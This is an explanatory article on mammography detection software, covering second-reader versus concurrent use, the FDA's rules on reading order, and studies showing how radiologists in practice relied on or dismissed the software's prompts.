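# Second-reader and concurrent use of detection software in mammography, and radiologists' independent search

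## How a mammogram is read and where detection software comes in

Detection software for mammography analyses an X-ray of the breast and marks places that may be cancer, so that a radiologist looks at them before deciding whether the woman needs further tests. Such software has been approved for clinical use since 1998 (*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, 2019). Older products are called CAD, for computer-aided detection. Newer ones use deep learning, in which a neural network learns to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms. Some products show the marks only after the radiologist has completed a reading without them, while others show them from the start. This timing may change how thoroughly the radiologist searches the rest of the image.

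### The screening mammogram and the recall decision

Screening mammography examines women who have no symptoms. A standard examination has four images, called views, with each breast shown once from above and once at an angle from the side. A cancer can appear as a mass, as a cluster of tiny calcium deposits (microcalcifications), as an asymmetry between the breasts or as a distortion of the normal tissue. Tomosynthesis, a later technique that rebuilds each view as a stack of thin slices, gives the radiologist many more images to read.

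The radiologist uses these images to decide whether to recall the woman, that is, to call her back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. A recall is not a diagnosis, and most women who come back turn out to have no cancer.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) gives figures for 1.8 million ordinary digital mammograms from US community practice between 2011 and 2018. Radiologists recalled 10.3% of the examinations and found 5.3 cancers per 1,000. They missed 0.8 per 1,000, where a missed cancer is one diagnosed within a year of a negative reading. For 10,000 examinations, that is roughly 1,030 recalls, 53 cancers found and 8 missed.

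| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 53 | 8 | 61 |
| No cancer | 977 | 8,962 | 9,939 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the radiologist recalls, here 53 of 61, or about 87%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom the radiologist does not recall, here 8,962 of 9,939, or about 90%. Although both figures are near 90%, only one in 19 recalled women has cancer, because so few women have it.

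Recall rates vary widely between countries. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) describes a European programme in which two radiologists read each of 22,673 examinations and discussed the doubtful ones. They recalled 3.1% of the women and found 5.07 cancers per 1,000. The detection rate was close to the American one, but the recall rate was less than a third as high.

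### Three ways to miss a visible cancer

Some missed cancers leave no trace on the mammogram, so no way of reading it would find them. But according to *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images.

Eye-tracking researchers sort such misses by where the reader looked and for how long. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody developed the scheme by studying clinicians searching for lung nodules on chest X-rays, and Wu and Wolfe's *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019) illustrates it with a breast image. In a search error, the reader never looks directly at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it briefly and moves on, with no sign of having noticed anything. In a decision error, the reader looks at it repeatedly or for a long time, evidently finding it worth attention, but then dismisses it.

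Recognition errors are distinguished from decision errors by how long the reader looked at the abnormality. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019) gives the original cut-off as 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) warns that a single cut-off may misclassify errors.

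In the lung study, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* (2025) cites estimates that 24% to 36% of the lesions missed in mammography were in areas the radiologist had not searched. The proportions vary with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* (2019) reports that in tomosynthesis, readers missed microcalcifications about equally through search and recognition errors, but missed masses mainly through recognition errors.

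A prompt is any symbol, outline or enhancement that software uses to mark a region, and it mainly helps with search errors. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator for manufacturers, defines detection devices as those intended to direct attention to portions of an image. A prompt can also help with recognition errors by bringing the radiologist's eye back for a longer look. It helps much less with decision errors, because the radiologist has already considered the region and a mark alone gives no reason to judge it differently.

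### What the software puts out

Older CAD puts symbols on the image. In *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2024) used one such product, ImageChecker, alongside a deep-learning product, Lunit INSIGHT. ImageChecker placed a triangle on calcifications, an asterisk on a mass or asymmetry, and a cross on a mass with calcifications. These symbols showed the radiologist the location and type of each finding, but not how suspicious it was.

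Lunit INSIGHT outlined or coloured the region and scored it from 0 to 100%, and also scored each breast. Transpara, another deep-learning product, scores regions too, and rates the whole examination from 1 to 10. The regulatory summary for Transpara 1.7, which the medical-software firm Innolitics keeps a copy of, describes the region scores as decision support. That description fits the decision error, because a high score gives the radiologist a reason to reconsider a region they had already dismissed.

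In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019) tested cmAssist, a deep-learning product that marks a region only if its score exceeds an adjustable threshold. A region that scores below the threshold is left unmarked but may still contain a cancer.

### Why most marks are false

*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) gives a figure of two false marks per examination, on average, for CAD. At that rate, the software makes 2,000 false marks when a thousand women are screened. About five of these women have a cancer that screening will find. If the software marks all five, the radiologist sees 400 false marks for every true one, the same ratio that the paper reports. Counting each cancer twice, once in each view of the breast, would reduce the ratio to 200 to one but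 change little in practice.

This is mostly because cancer is rare. Software that made only one false mark per examination would still make 200 for each cancer. To make no more false marks than true ones, it would have to be limited to one false mark per 200 women.

Deep learning has reduced the number of false marks, but they still far outnumber true ones. Mayo and colleagues ran the deep-learning product cmAssist and an older CAD product on the same 245 mammograms from 2013. The older product made 0.92 false marks per image, or 3.7 per four-view examination, and put at least one on 83% of the cancer-free examinations. cmAssist made 0.29 per image, or 1.2 per examination, and put at least one on 52%. At five cancers per thousand women, that is still more than 200 false marks for each true one. The set contained only three cancers, too few to show how often either product misses cancer. The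 false-mark rate for cmAssist also varies between studies. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* (2023) reports 3.9 per mammogram.

Radiologists dismiss most of the marks that detection software makes. In an early clinical study by Freer and Ulissey, summarised in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), the radiologist rejected 97.4% of them. Rejecting a mark is nearly always right, but a radiologist can also miss a cancer by rejecting a correct mark.

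### One examination in three reading modes

A woman might have a small, faint cancer in her left breast that the software does not mark. In her right breast, the software might mark calcium in an artery wall and a normal lymph node, both common false marks in older CAD.

In second-reader use, the radiologist first does an unaided reading, searching the four views of both breasts without any marks and deciding whether to recall the woman. The software's output then appears. The radiologist goes back to the two marked places, recognises the artery and the lymph node, and dismisses both. Marks may lead the radiologist to add a recall, but if the unaided reading found the faint cancer, the radiologist should not drop it because it is unmarked. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* states that radiologists must not disregard findings that CAD leaves unmarked. The chance of finding this cancer is then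 the same as without software, provided that the radiologist does not read less carefully because a check will follow.

In concurrent use, the software's output is available from the start or at any time during the reading. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* entry for Transpara 2, in the US government's register of medical devices, describes the product as a concurrent reading aid. The radiologist may open the views with both marks already on the right breast, and will probably look there first. A radiologist who then searches everything has much the same chance of finding the faint cancer as before, but one who assumes the unmarked left breast is clear may never look where the cancer is. A low score for the whole examination could have the same effect on the search of all four views.

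In first-reader use, the radiologist examines only, or mainly, the areas the software has marked. A radiologist who examines only those areas can't find a cancer the software missed. For example, if the software marks an artery and a lymph node but not a cancer, the radiologist will check the artery and the lymph node and miss the cancer.

All three modes direct the radiologist to a cancer the software has marked, but they differ in how likely the radiologist is to find one it has not marked. The difference between concurrent and first-reader use also depends on the radiologist's behaviour, since a hurried radiologist can slip from one to the other without any change on the screen.

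The difference in timing affects how manufacturers test their products. For second-reader devices, the FDA guidance suggests that radiologists read each case without the software's output and then again with it in the same session. For concurrent devices, it suggests doing the two readings in separate sessions at least four weeks apart, so that radiologists do not remember the cases.

### Software as second reader, and double reading by two people

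The term "second reader" causes confusion because in much of the European literature it means a person rather than software. In double reading, two people read the same mammogram, and in the blinded form neither knows the other's opinion. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). The first radiologist recalled 3.0% of the women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000. Adding the second radiologist raised recall to 3.6% and detection to 7.0 per 1,000, which amounted to 82 more cancers.

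The second radiologist searched the whole examination afresh. In the Dutch programme, either radiologist could also have a woman recalled even if the other had seen nothing. Software used as a second reader only marks suspicious areas, and a mark leads to a recall only if the radiologist who has just read the images accepts it.

Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say whether one radiologist with CAD can replace two radiologists. The best study they found was a British trial by Gilbert and colleagues from 2006–07, which used scanned film mammograms from 28,204 women. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the reader with CAD recalled more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. Although the totals were nearly equal, only 170 of the 227 cancers were found by both strategies.

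### Independent search

Independent search is the radiologist's own search of the whole examination, uninfluenced by the presence or absence of software prompts. The radiologist does not have to look directly at every part of the image. Wu and Wolfe describe looking at less of the image as a sign of growing expertise, and radiologists may inspect only about half of a mammogram before calling it clear. The search is independent because radiologists choose where to look using their own knowledge of where and how cancers appear.

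If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, only the radiologist's own search can find it. Azavedo and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 98% to 99% for older CAD on cancers that show as microcalcifications, but only 15% to 20% of screen-detected cancers show that way. For the rest, sensitivity ranged from 75% to 89% and fell to 50% in some cases. Older CAD would therefore usually leave about 10 to 20 of every 100 cancers unmarked. The share is larger among difficult cases. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), a film-era test, included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light between two screening rounds. CAD marked 16 of them on the earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as negative. Deep-learning products also miss some cancers. One of them, cmAssist, found 80% of invasive lobular cancers, a type that often shows only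 as an ill-defined mass or a distortion.

Radiologists may not be able to tell afterwards whether their search was complete. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to point to where they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else might have looked.

Direct evidence on how prompts change the search is still limited, and some of it comes from outside mammography. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and also looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues note that in mammography, Gommers and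 colleagues found that readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate. The chest experiment was small, and the session with boxes always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Twelve of the X-rays showed a nodule but had no box. Two of the radiologists found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes, while the third found two in that session and eight in the session without boxes.

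## The rule that prompts come after a complete unaided reading

Second-reader use in the United States dates from the approval of the first CAD system for mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. The system scanned film mammograms with a laser and showed marked copies on video monitors. The FDA received R2's application on 16 December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the system is meant to draw the radiologist's attention to marked regions after the initial reading and so reduce "observational oversights".

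In a paper its press office issued three days later, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists missed about 20 cancers for every 80 that screening found. About half of the missed cancers had visible features that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half had features that looked benign. The overlooked cancers, which ImageChecker was meant to catch, correspond roughly to search and recognition errors, and the benign-looking ones to decision errors.

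### Where the order came from

The FDA already had a precedent in cervical screening. In 1995 it approved two computer systems for Pap smears, but only to rescreen slides that people had already examined under a microscope and judged negative. FDA (1996) describes this limit in its summary of a public workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, held that January to start work on guidance.

At the same workshop, Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago proposed a similar role for software in mammography. He said a second human reader could find up to 15% more cancers, but only about 5% of US practices used one. Schmidt's group had already run its software on more than 5,000 mammograms. Among the first 1,149 patients, it marked 86% of the cancers that screening found, and in retrospective tests it marked about half of the lesions that radiologists had missed. Schmidt thought the software was ready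 for clinical use as a second reader, with the radiologist keeping the final decision. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 had been founded to market the Chicago technology.

Other speakers worried about how such devices would affect their users. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories warned that people who read Pap smears might become complacent and detect less. David Zahniser of Cytyc, a company developing Pap smear devices, said studies should consider whether a device raises or lowers vigilance in actual use. Showing the marks only after a complete reading reduces the risk of complacency, although the 1998 approval statement mentions only oversights.

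### What the radiologist had to do

The press paper describes the basic sequence for ImageChecker. The FDA's 2002 summary for a competing film product, Second Look, which Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (TM)* reproduces, is more explicit about the decisions. Together they give five steps:

1. The radiologist reads the whole mammogram in the conventional way, without marks.
2. The radiologist decides provisionally whether the woman needs further tests.
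3. The radiologist displays the marks, or turns to a printout of them.
4. The radiologist looks again at the marked places on the original mammogram.
5. The radiologist makes the final decision from the mammogram and the clinical information, not from the marked copy.

If Second Look made no marks, the radiologist did not need to look again, so the unaided reading was the only search for any cancer the software had missed. The FDA's summary concludes that Second Look does not increase the potential for missed lesions "when Second Look™ is used as labeled". Labeled use includes a complete and careful first reading.

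Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for a later digital version of the software, tells users to activate the marks only after the first reading. It also warns that the software does not mark every lesion, and that a missing mark should not dissuade the user from working up a finding.

Radiologists complete an unaided reading before they see the prompts because the software can miss cancers. According to Hologic, at the factory settings it marked 97% of cancers that appeared as calcifications and 88% of those that appeared as masses, and it was less sensitive to masses larger than 2.5 cm. It could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones to find changes, and Hologic had not designed it to detect skin thickening or a retracted nipple. A radiologist might have good reason to recall a woman for any of these findings.

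### Marking a cancer and recalling the woman

The FDA's outside advisers on radiology met once between R2's application and the approval, on 11 May 1998, according to FDA's list of panel meetings. The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported that they endorsed the product unanimously (*R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*). William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told them that ImageChecker could identify and mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than would be found without it.

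That figure counts what the software could mark, not how many of those women radiologists would then recall. The press paper also reported that radiologists' detection rate rose from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. By the FDA's own estimate, only about ten of the 20 missed cancers had been overlooked. If the gain came from those cancers alone, radiologists would have found nearly four in five of them. R2 claimed that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of overlooked cancers, so radiologists would have had to act on about nine in ten of the correct marks while dismissing a far larger number of false ones.

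Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the system, which cost $179,500, was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

R2 later replaced one of its claims with a lower, narrower one. Its labelling had put the benefit at 30,500 additional cancers detected early for every 100,000 that screening currently found. In February 2002 the FDA approved a new claim of earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers among women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before (Beudamed, *P970058 S012*).

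Second Look and MammoReader, which the FDA approved in January 2002, each came with an explicit estimate of how many marks would lead to action. MammoReader's FDA summary appears in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, under the name of its former competitor. Both manufacturers collected mammograms that radiologists had read as negative before the women were diagnosed with cancer. Three radiologists then judged which of the cancers deserved further tests, and the manufacturers ran their software on the same films.

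| | Second Look | MammoReader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers that at least one of the three radiologists would have acted on | 177 | 165 |
| Of these, cancers the software marked | 111 (63%) | 106 (64%) |
| Of these, cancers a radiologist would be expected to act on after seeing the mark | 80 (45%) | 75 (45%) |

To get the last row, the manufacturers weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three radiologists who would have acted on it. A cancer that only one of them found suspicious counted as a third. In both cases, this weighting reduced the estimated number of marked cancers by about 30%.

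The FDA's summary treats the Second Look estimate as a minimum. The three radiologists had searched the films without help, and some may have failed to act on a cancer only because they did not notice it, in which case a mark would have helped. The MammoReader radiologists already had the later films and reports, so they knew where each cancer was when judging whether it deserved a recall. Both estimates also assume that a radiologist gives a correct mark proper attention, although MammoReader averaged 3.3 false marks per cancer-free examination. No radiologist read these missed cancers with the marks on display, so the last row is a calculation rather than an observed result.

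To measure the effect on recall, the manufacturers observed radiologists using the marks. In the Second Look test, ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms and recommended further work-up for 657 women. After looking at the software's output, they added 20 more, an increase of 3%. In the MammoReader test, radiologists recalled 15.1% of cases without the software and 18.1% with it, a relative increase of 20%. The Second Look radiologists were reconsidering a decision they had just made, whereas the MammoReader test compared separate aided and unaided readings.

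### The same order in later labels

MammoReader and Second Look had almost the same indication wording as ImageChecker. Kodak's Mammography CAD Engine followed in November 2004 (wording in Innolitics' *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE*). The wording changed slightly with M-Vu, for digitised film, and AccuDetect, for digital mammograms (FDA summaries in Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*). The rule that the physician reads first also carried over to machine-learning software for other images. FDA (2023) cleared VisiRad XR, which marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays, for use only after a physician's initial interpretation.

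| Product | FDA decision | When the radiologist or other physician should use the marks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker M1000 | June 1998 | After the initial reading |
| MammoReader | January 2002 | "after the initial reading has been completed" |
| Second Look | January 2002 | "after the initial reading has been completed" |
| Kodak Mammography CAD Engine | November 2004 | "after the initial unaided reading" |
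| M-Vu | January 2012 | "after completing an initial read" |
| AccuDetect 6.1.0 | August 2013 | "after completing an initial read" |
| VisiRad XR (chest X-ray) | August 2023 | "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation" |

The evidence improved even though the rule stayed the same. For M-Vu, 21 radiologists read 280 film mammograms. They recorded an assessment of each case before looking at the marks and another afterwards. Average sensitivity rose from 86.5% to 90.1%, so the marks led the radiologists to recall about a quarter of the cancers they had just missed. Specificity fell from 64.9% to 62.3%. This evidence was better because it measured the decisions radiologists made after seeing the marks, although half the women in the test had cancer.

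AccuDetect's test used the same order with 12 radiologists and 240 cases. Sensitivity rose from 91.9% to 93.4%, and specificity rose from 65.5% to 70.3%. For specificity to rise, the radiologists must have withdrawn some recalls after seeing the output. This is right when the woman has no cancer, but a radiologist who withdraws recalls because the software made no mark, which Hologic's manual warned against, will sometimes withdraw one for a real cancer. The test shows that radiologists may use the output to dismiss findings as well as to add them, even after a complete unaided reading.

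### An instruction, not a lock

In the AccuDetect test, radiologists could not change their unaided findings once the system had stored them. For clinical use, the instructions told the radiologist to review the images thoroughly before switching on the marks. In the clinical steps described in the FDA's summaries for these products, the radiologist makes an initial assessment but does not have to record it. A hospital would have no way to tell afterwards whether a radiologist had searched both breasts before looking at the marks or had glanced at the images for a few seconds.

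The equipment sometimes made it easy for radiologists to see the software's marks before finishing an unaided reading. Second Look printed its marks on a sheet of paper, which the operator put in the patient's folder before the radiologist opened it. With digital mammograms, the detection software often did not control the screen. Hologic's server sent its results to a separate workstation, sometimes from another company, where the radiologist displayed them.

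VisiRad XR's layout gives the unaided reading some protection. The software returns a marked copy of the chest X-ray, which sits behind the original in the viewer, so the physician normally sees the unmarked image first. But the physician can switch to the copy at any time. If the software has found nothing, the copy shows "No Nodules/Masses Found", and a physician who sees that message early may search the original less carefully.

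An FDA indication limits what a manufacturer may claim for a product, but it does not oblige a doctor to use the product that way. Following the rule was therefore up to radiologists, and they had a reason to skip it, since a full reading followed by a second look takes longer than a single reading with marks. In the Second Look study, however, radiologists estimated that the extra time was no more than 20% of reading time in 92% of cases.

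### The 2008 panel

On 4 and 5 March 2008 the FDA asked its Radiological Devices Panel how manufacturers should test CAD. The agenda in the meeting notice, FDA (2008), included the use of these devices in clinical decisions. Manufacturers hoped the meeting would help clear a backlog of delayed applications that had been growing since 2007, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck*.

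On the first day, which covered mammography, FDA statistician Thomas Gwise said that most manufacturers had submitted their software for second-reader use. According to Medical Device Daily, he also saw a problem with testing it in that order, because radiologists who know that the software will follow may search harder than usual in the unaided reading. This may have happened in the Second Look study, where radiologists recommended work-up for 16.6% of women before seeing any marks, compared with 13.3% in the preceding months. However, the FDA attributed the difference to ordinary variation in its summary.

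On the second day, Sophie Paquerault of the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation discussed chest software. She said that radiologists did not all read in the same order, and that second-reader use of chest X-ray CAD "may not be adequately controlled at the software level", so manufacturers might have to test every way of reading. The agency was also concerned that prompts, together with the amount of data, could lead a radiologist to stop before completing an exhaustive review. With CT, prompts could also reduce interest in abnormalities that the software was not designed to find.

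For mammography, the panel similarly recommended that the FDA require manufacturers to test their products in both sequential and concurrent reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. In sequential reading, the radiologist reads the case unaided and then again with the software's marks, as the second-reader label requires.

Medical Device Daily objected that the FDA was increasingly making companies test off-label use, meaning use outside the approved indication, as a condition of approval, and said the agency had no legal power to do so. The complaint has some force, because a company would have to pay for a trial of something it told its customers not to do. But if many radiologists open the marks before completing the unaided reading, a second-reader trial shows little about how the software benefits patients in practice.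 A lock that guaranteed the order would have been another solution, since the company would then have had less reason to test any other order.

The panel's advice did not become a general requirement. The FDA approved M-Vu in 2012 and AccuDetect in 2013, and both manufacturers' reader studies used only the sequential order. The agency's advisers had become more relaxed about reader studies, concluding in November 2009 that some new or modified products might not need clinical studies. For such a product, no one would test the effect of reading order before it reached the clinic.

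### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA published its guidance on clinical testing of detection software in July 2012, after considering the advice of both panel meetings. The guidance lists the timing of the output, "concurrent or second read", among the factors that can affect radiologists' performance, along with the number, size and shape of the marks and what the radiologist knows about the abnormalities the software can detect. The test should show that the device is safe and effective when used according to its proposed labelling. The manufacturer can therefore choose a reading mode and test that one, which is less than the 2008 panel wanted. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach.

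A larger legal change took effect on 21 February 2020, when FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved mammography CAD from class III, the agency's highest risk class, to class II. Before then, each new product needed its own premarket approval. A manufacturer can now usually reach the market by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and meets a set of special requirements.

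Under these requirements, the unaided reading does not have to come first. The manufacturer must describe the intended reading protocol and the training it requires in the labelling. It must also show that the device improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. The FDA had approved concurrent display for a tomosynthesis product in 2017, and in the 2020 order it confirmed that detection software for concurrent reading would probably fall under the new rules.

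One commenter on the proposal asked the FDA to require periodic retraining, so that clinicians would keep to the right reading protocol, and to collect data on performance after products went on sale. The FDA refused both requests. It acknowledged that physicians might misuse the devices but thought the labelling requirements would address that risk. It also cited nearly 20 years of experience with such software and noted that there had been no device reports about it in the previous ten years.

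That absence is weak evidence that radiologists were following the rule. Hospitals and manufacturers file device reports when they suspect a product has malfunctioned or caused harm. If a radiologist looks at the marks first, searches the rest of the breast too quickly and misses an unmarked cancer, the software has worked as designed. The miss would look like any other, so probably no one would connect it with the order of reading.

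The FDA reissued its testing guidance in January 2020 to match the reclassification and made minor updates in September 2022. In 2026 the FDA still listed the 2022 version as final. In June 2023 the FDA added a note to a companion guidance, which covers colon and lung software but not mammography. The note changed only how much software documentation manufacturers should submit.

The FDA has cleared products with opposite reading orders under the current regulation. On 3 August 2023 it cleared VisiRad XR for use only after an initial interpretation. Seven weeks later it cleared Overjet's software for finding signs of disease around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays. Innolitics lists that software as "concurrent read" under the same regulation.

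## What radiologists did with prompts in the clinic

Manufacturers told radiologists to finish an unaided reading before looking at the software's marks but relied on them to do so, and few researchers checked whether they did. Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006) reported the most direct evidence in *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*. They watched ten experienced radiologists read 635 mammograms during ordinary clinical work and recorded how they used computer-aided detection (CAD). Most did not follow the instructions, and they departed from them in different ways when looking for microcalcifications than when looking for masses.

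### Ten radiologists at work

Microcalcifications are so small that a careful reader of film mammograms goes over every image with a magnifying glass. People often compare them to grains of sand or salt (Hartswood, 1999, *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography*). Only a few of the ten radiologists searched this way. Most let CAD find the clusters and largely ignored unmarked areas, which Zheng and colleagues describe as using CAD almost as a "pre-screening" tool. When CAD had marked a cluster, the radiologists scanned the whole set of images for others in fewer than 15% of cases.

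Three of the ten radiologists did most of the careful searches. They volunteered that they knew they were exceptions, and said they thought they were slower than their colleagues. If all ten read similar numbers of examinations, the other seven scanned everything in at most about 10% of cases.

Most of the radiologists often dismissed marks for possible masses, especially when a mark appeared in only one of the two views of the breast. A radiologist could therefore be using the same software in two ways during one examination. Its use for microcalcifications came close to first-reader use, while radiologists seem to have relied mainly on their own judgement for masses.

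These observations covered only ten radiologists, apparently from one group, and colleagues may pick up each other's habits. The radiologists read film, and scanning it with a magnifying glass is different from enlarging an image on a screen. They also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful, so their usual practice may have been further from the rule. The observers recorded how the radiologists worked, but not how many cancers they missed as a result.

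### Why specks invite the shortcut

A radiologist has more to gain by skipping the search for microcalcifications than by skipping the search for masses. A mass is usually large enough to see without magnification, and the radiologist looks for it while comparing the two breasts and the two views. Searching for microcalcifications takes an additional pass over every image, and the radiologist usually finds nothing that matters.

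CAD is also much better at finding microcalcifications than other signs of cancer. In the figures that Azavedo and colleagues cite, it misses 1% or 2% of cancers that appear as microcalcifications, but usually 11% to 25% of the others. A radiologist would notice an even larger difference at work, because most cancers appear in other ways. At the American detection rate of 5.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about one examination in 1,000 has a cancer that appears as microcalcifications. CAD would leave one of these unmarked roughly every 50,000 to 125,000 examinations. The readers in Gilbert's British trial each read more than 5,000 examinations a year. At that rate, a radiologist would see an unmarked cancer of this type about once in 10 to 25 years, but two to six unmarked cancers of other types every year.

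Radiologists would therefore learn from experience to trust CAD with specks and to be wary of it with masses. They would not learn much about when it misses specks, because a radiologist who looks only at marked clusters will pass over an unmarked one and may never hear about the cancer. The published sensitivities are probably also too high, because researchers can only test the software on cancers that someone has already identified.

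If the figures are roughly right, radiologists miss few cancers by taking the shortcut. The danger is that they may keep taking it with software that is less sensitive to microcalcifications, or may start to treat unmarked areas as free of masses too.

Marks for masses are harder to check. Hartswood explains that a mammogram flattens the breast into two dimensions, so overlapping normal tissue can look like a mass. An overlap usually disappears when the breast is seen from another angle, which gives radiologists good reason to doubt a mark that appears in only one view. But normal tissue can also hide a real cancer in one view, so a radiologist who always dismisses single-view marks will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

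### How British readers explained prompts to themselves

Researchers in Britain looked more closely at what readers thought a prompt meant. They used ethnography, watching readers at work and asking them to explain what they were doing. The researchers often use the term "readers" because some of the people who read mammograms in Britain are not radiologists.

*Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) reports fieldwork at six screening centres, two in Scotland and four in England. Readers fitted the work around their other duties, often in a quiet moment or at the end of the day, and might read 50 to 150 mammograms in a session. Only one centre hid the first reader's opinion from the second, so readers elsewhere were used to seeing someone else's judgement. Designers of prompting systems, however, intended a prompt only to draw attention to a place, and readers were not supposed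 to attach any clinical meaning to its presence or absence.

An Edinburgh team tested this idea with PROMAM, a research system that printed its prompts on a sheet of paper. Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) describe in *Prompting in practice* how five radiologists at a Scottish screening centre read sets drawn from 2,002 old cases, 102 of them cancers. Their instructions were to examine the films, then look at the prompt sheet, then record a decision. In training, the team had stressed that radiologists should judge a finding only by what they saw on the film.

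The radiologists did not manage to keep the prompts from influencing their judgements. In 11 of 16 interviews after sessions with prompts, they said prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Sometimes a prompt had worked as intended, by pointing to something they had overlooked. But one radiologist described being undecided about whether to recall a woman and doing so because the system had marked the finding. The same radiologist found the absence of a prompt reassuring, but added that it might be "falsely reassuring sometimes".

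The decisions themselves point the same way. A second member of the group read each case without prompts, so the team could look at the women whom only one of the two had recalled:

| | Feature correctly prompted | Feature not correctly prompted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled only by the reader with prompts | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Recalled only by the reader without prompts | 31 | 65 | 96 |

Hartswood and colleagues conclude that prompts influenced decisions, because the share of correctly prompted recalls is higher in the first row. Readers with prompts made only slightly more recalls for prompted features but about half as many for unprompted ones, which suggests that they may have noticed unprompted features and dismissed them because the system had not marked them. This would benefit women without cancer but seriously harm any woman who had it. The comparison is rough, because the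 five radiologists did not all read the same number of cases with and without prompts.

PROMAM wrongly prompted 54% of cases for microcalcifications and 66% for masses. Radiologists also saved effort by learning to tell from the sheet alone that some prompts were probably false, such as those at the bottom edge of the film. One said that "sometimes you don't even bother looking" at these, but worried that there might be a real lesion there one day.

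Radiologists also learned to predict prompts. While looking at the films, a radiologist would notice a harmless feature that the system was likely to mark, and could then dismiss the prompt without checking the feature again. One estimated that she could do this about half the time. The team thought prediction was the better habit, because the radiologist had already judged the feature from the film. Prediction is possible only when the radiologist reads the films before seeing the prompts.

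Readers behaved similarly with commercial CAD. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) describe this in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, which brings together several studies of ImageChecker in Britain. The ethnographers among them observed readers for about a month in total, partly during a trial and partly in everyday screening. They filmed the sessions, asked readers to think aloud and reviewed difficult cases with them afterwards.

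Readers wanted to know why the software had marked each place. Sometimes they had no idea, and sometimes they had an explanation, such as several layers of normal tissue combining into a shadow that looked like a mass. Over time they built up what the researchers call a "biography" of the software, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark, and they read with these beliefs in mind. They valued its consistency and its ability to point out subtle signs, but complained that it marked too many of the wrong things and missed obvious features.

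The trial's organisers had advised readers to treat a prompt only as a reason to look, but readers sometimes treated it as evidence. One reader, viewing the mammograms of a woman with dense breasts, said of a prompted feature that she would "probably let it go" without the prompt. Having seen the prompt, she said she would probably recall the woman, although the feature did not look like a mass. Other readers took the absence of a prompt as evidence that a recall was unnecessary.

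A missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer in two ways. The reader might search less carefully and never notice the cancer, or might notice it, feel unsure and decide against recall because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think the second is a plausible explanation for the harm they saw in experiments with wrong prompts. They found no evidence of the first in their own studies, but a less careful search is easy to miss, and readers are poor at reporting where they have looked. Zheng and colleagues did observe radiologists searching less, at least for microcalcifications. A complete unaided reading protects against a less careful search, but the AccuDetect test suggested that it does not stop readers from dismissing a cancer they have noticed because the software did not mark it.

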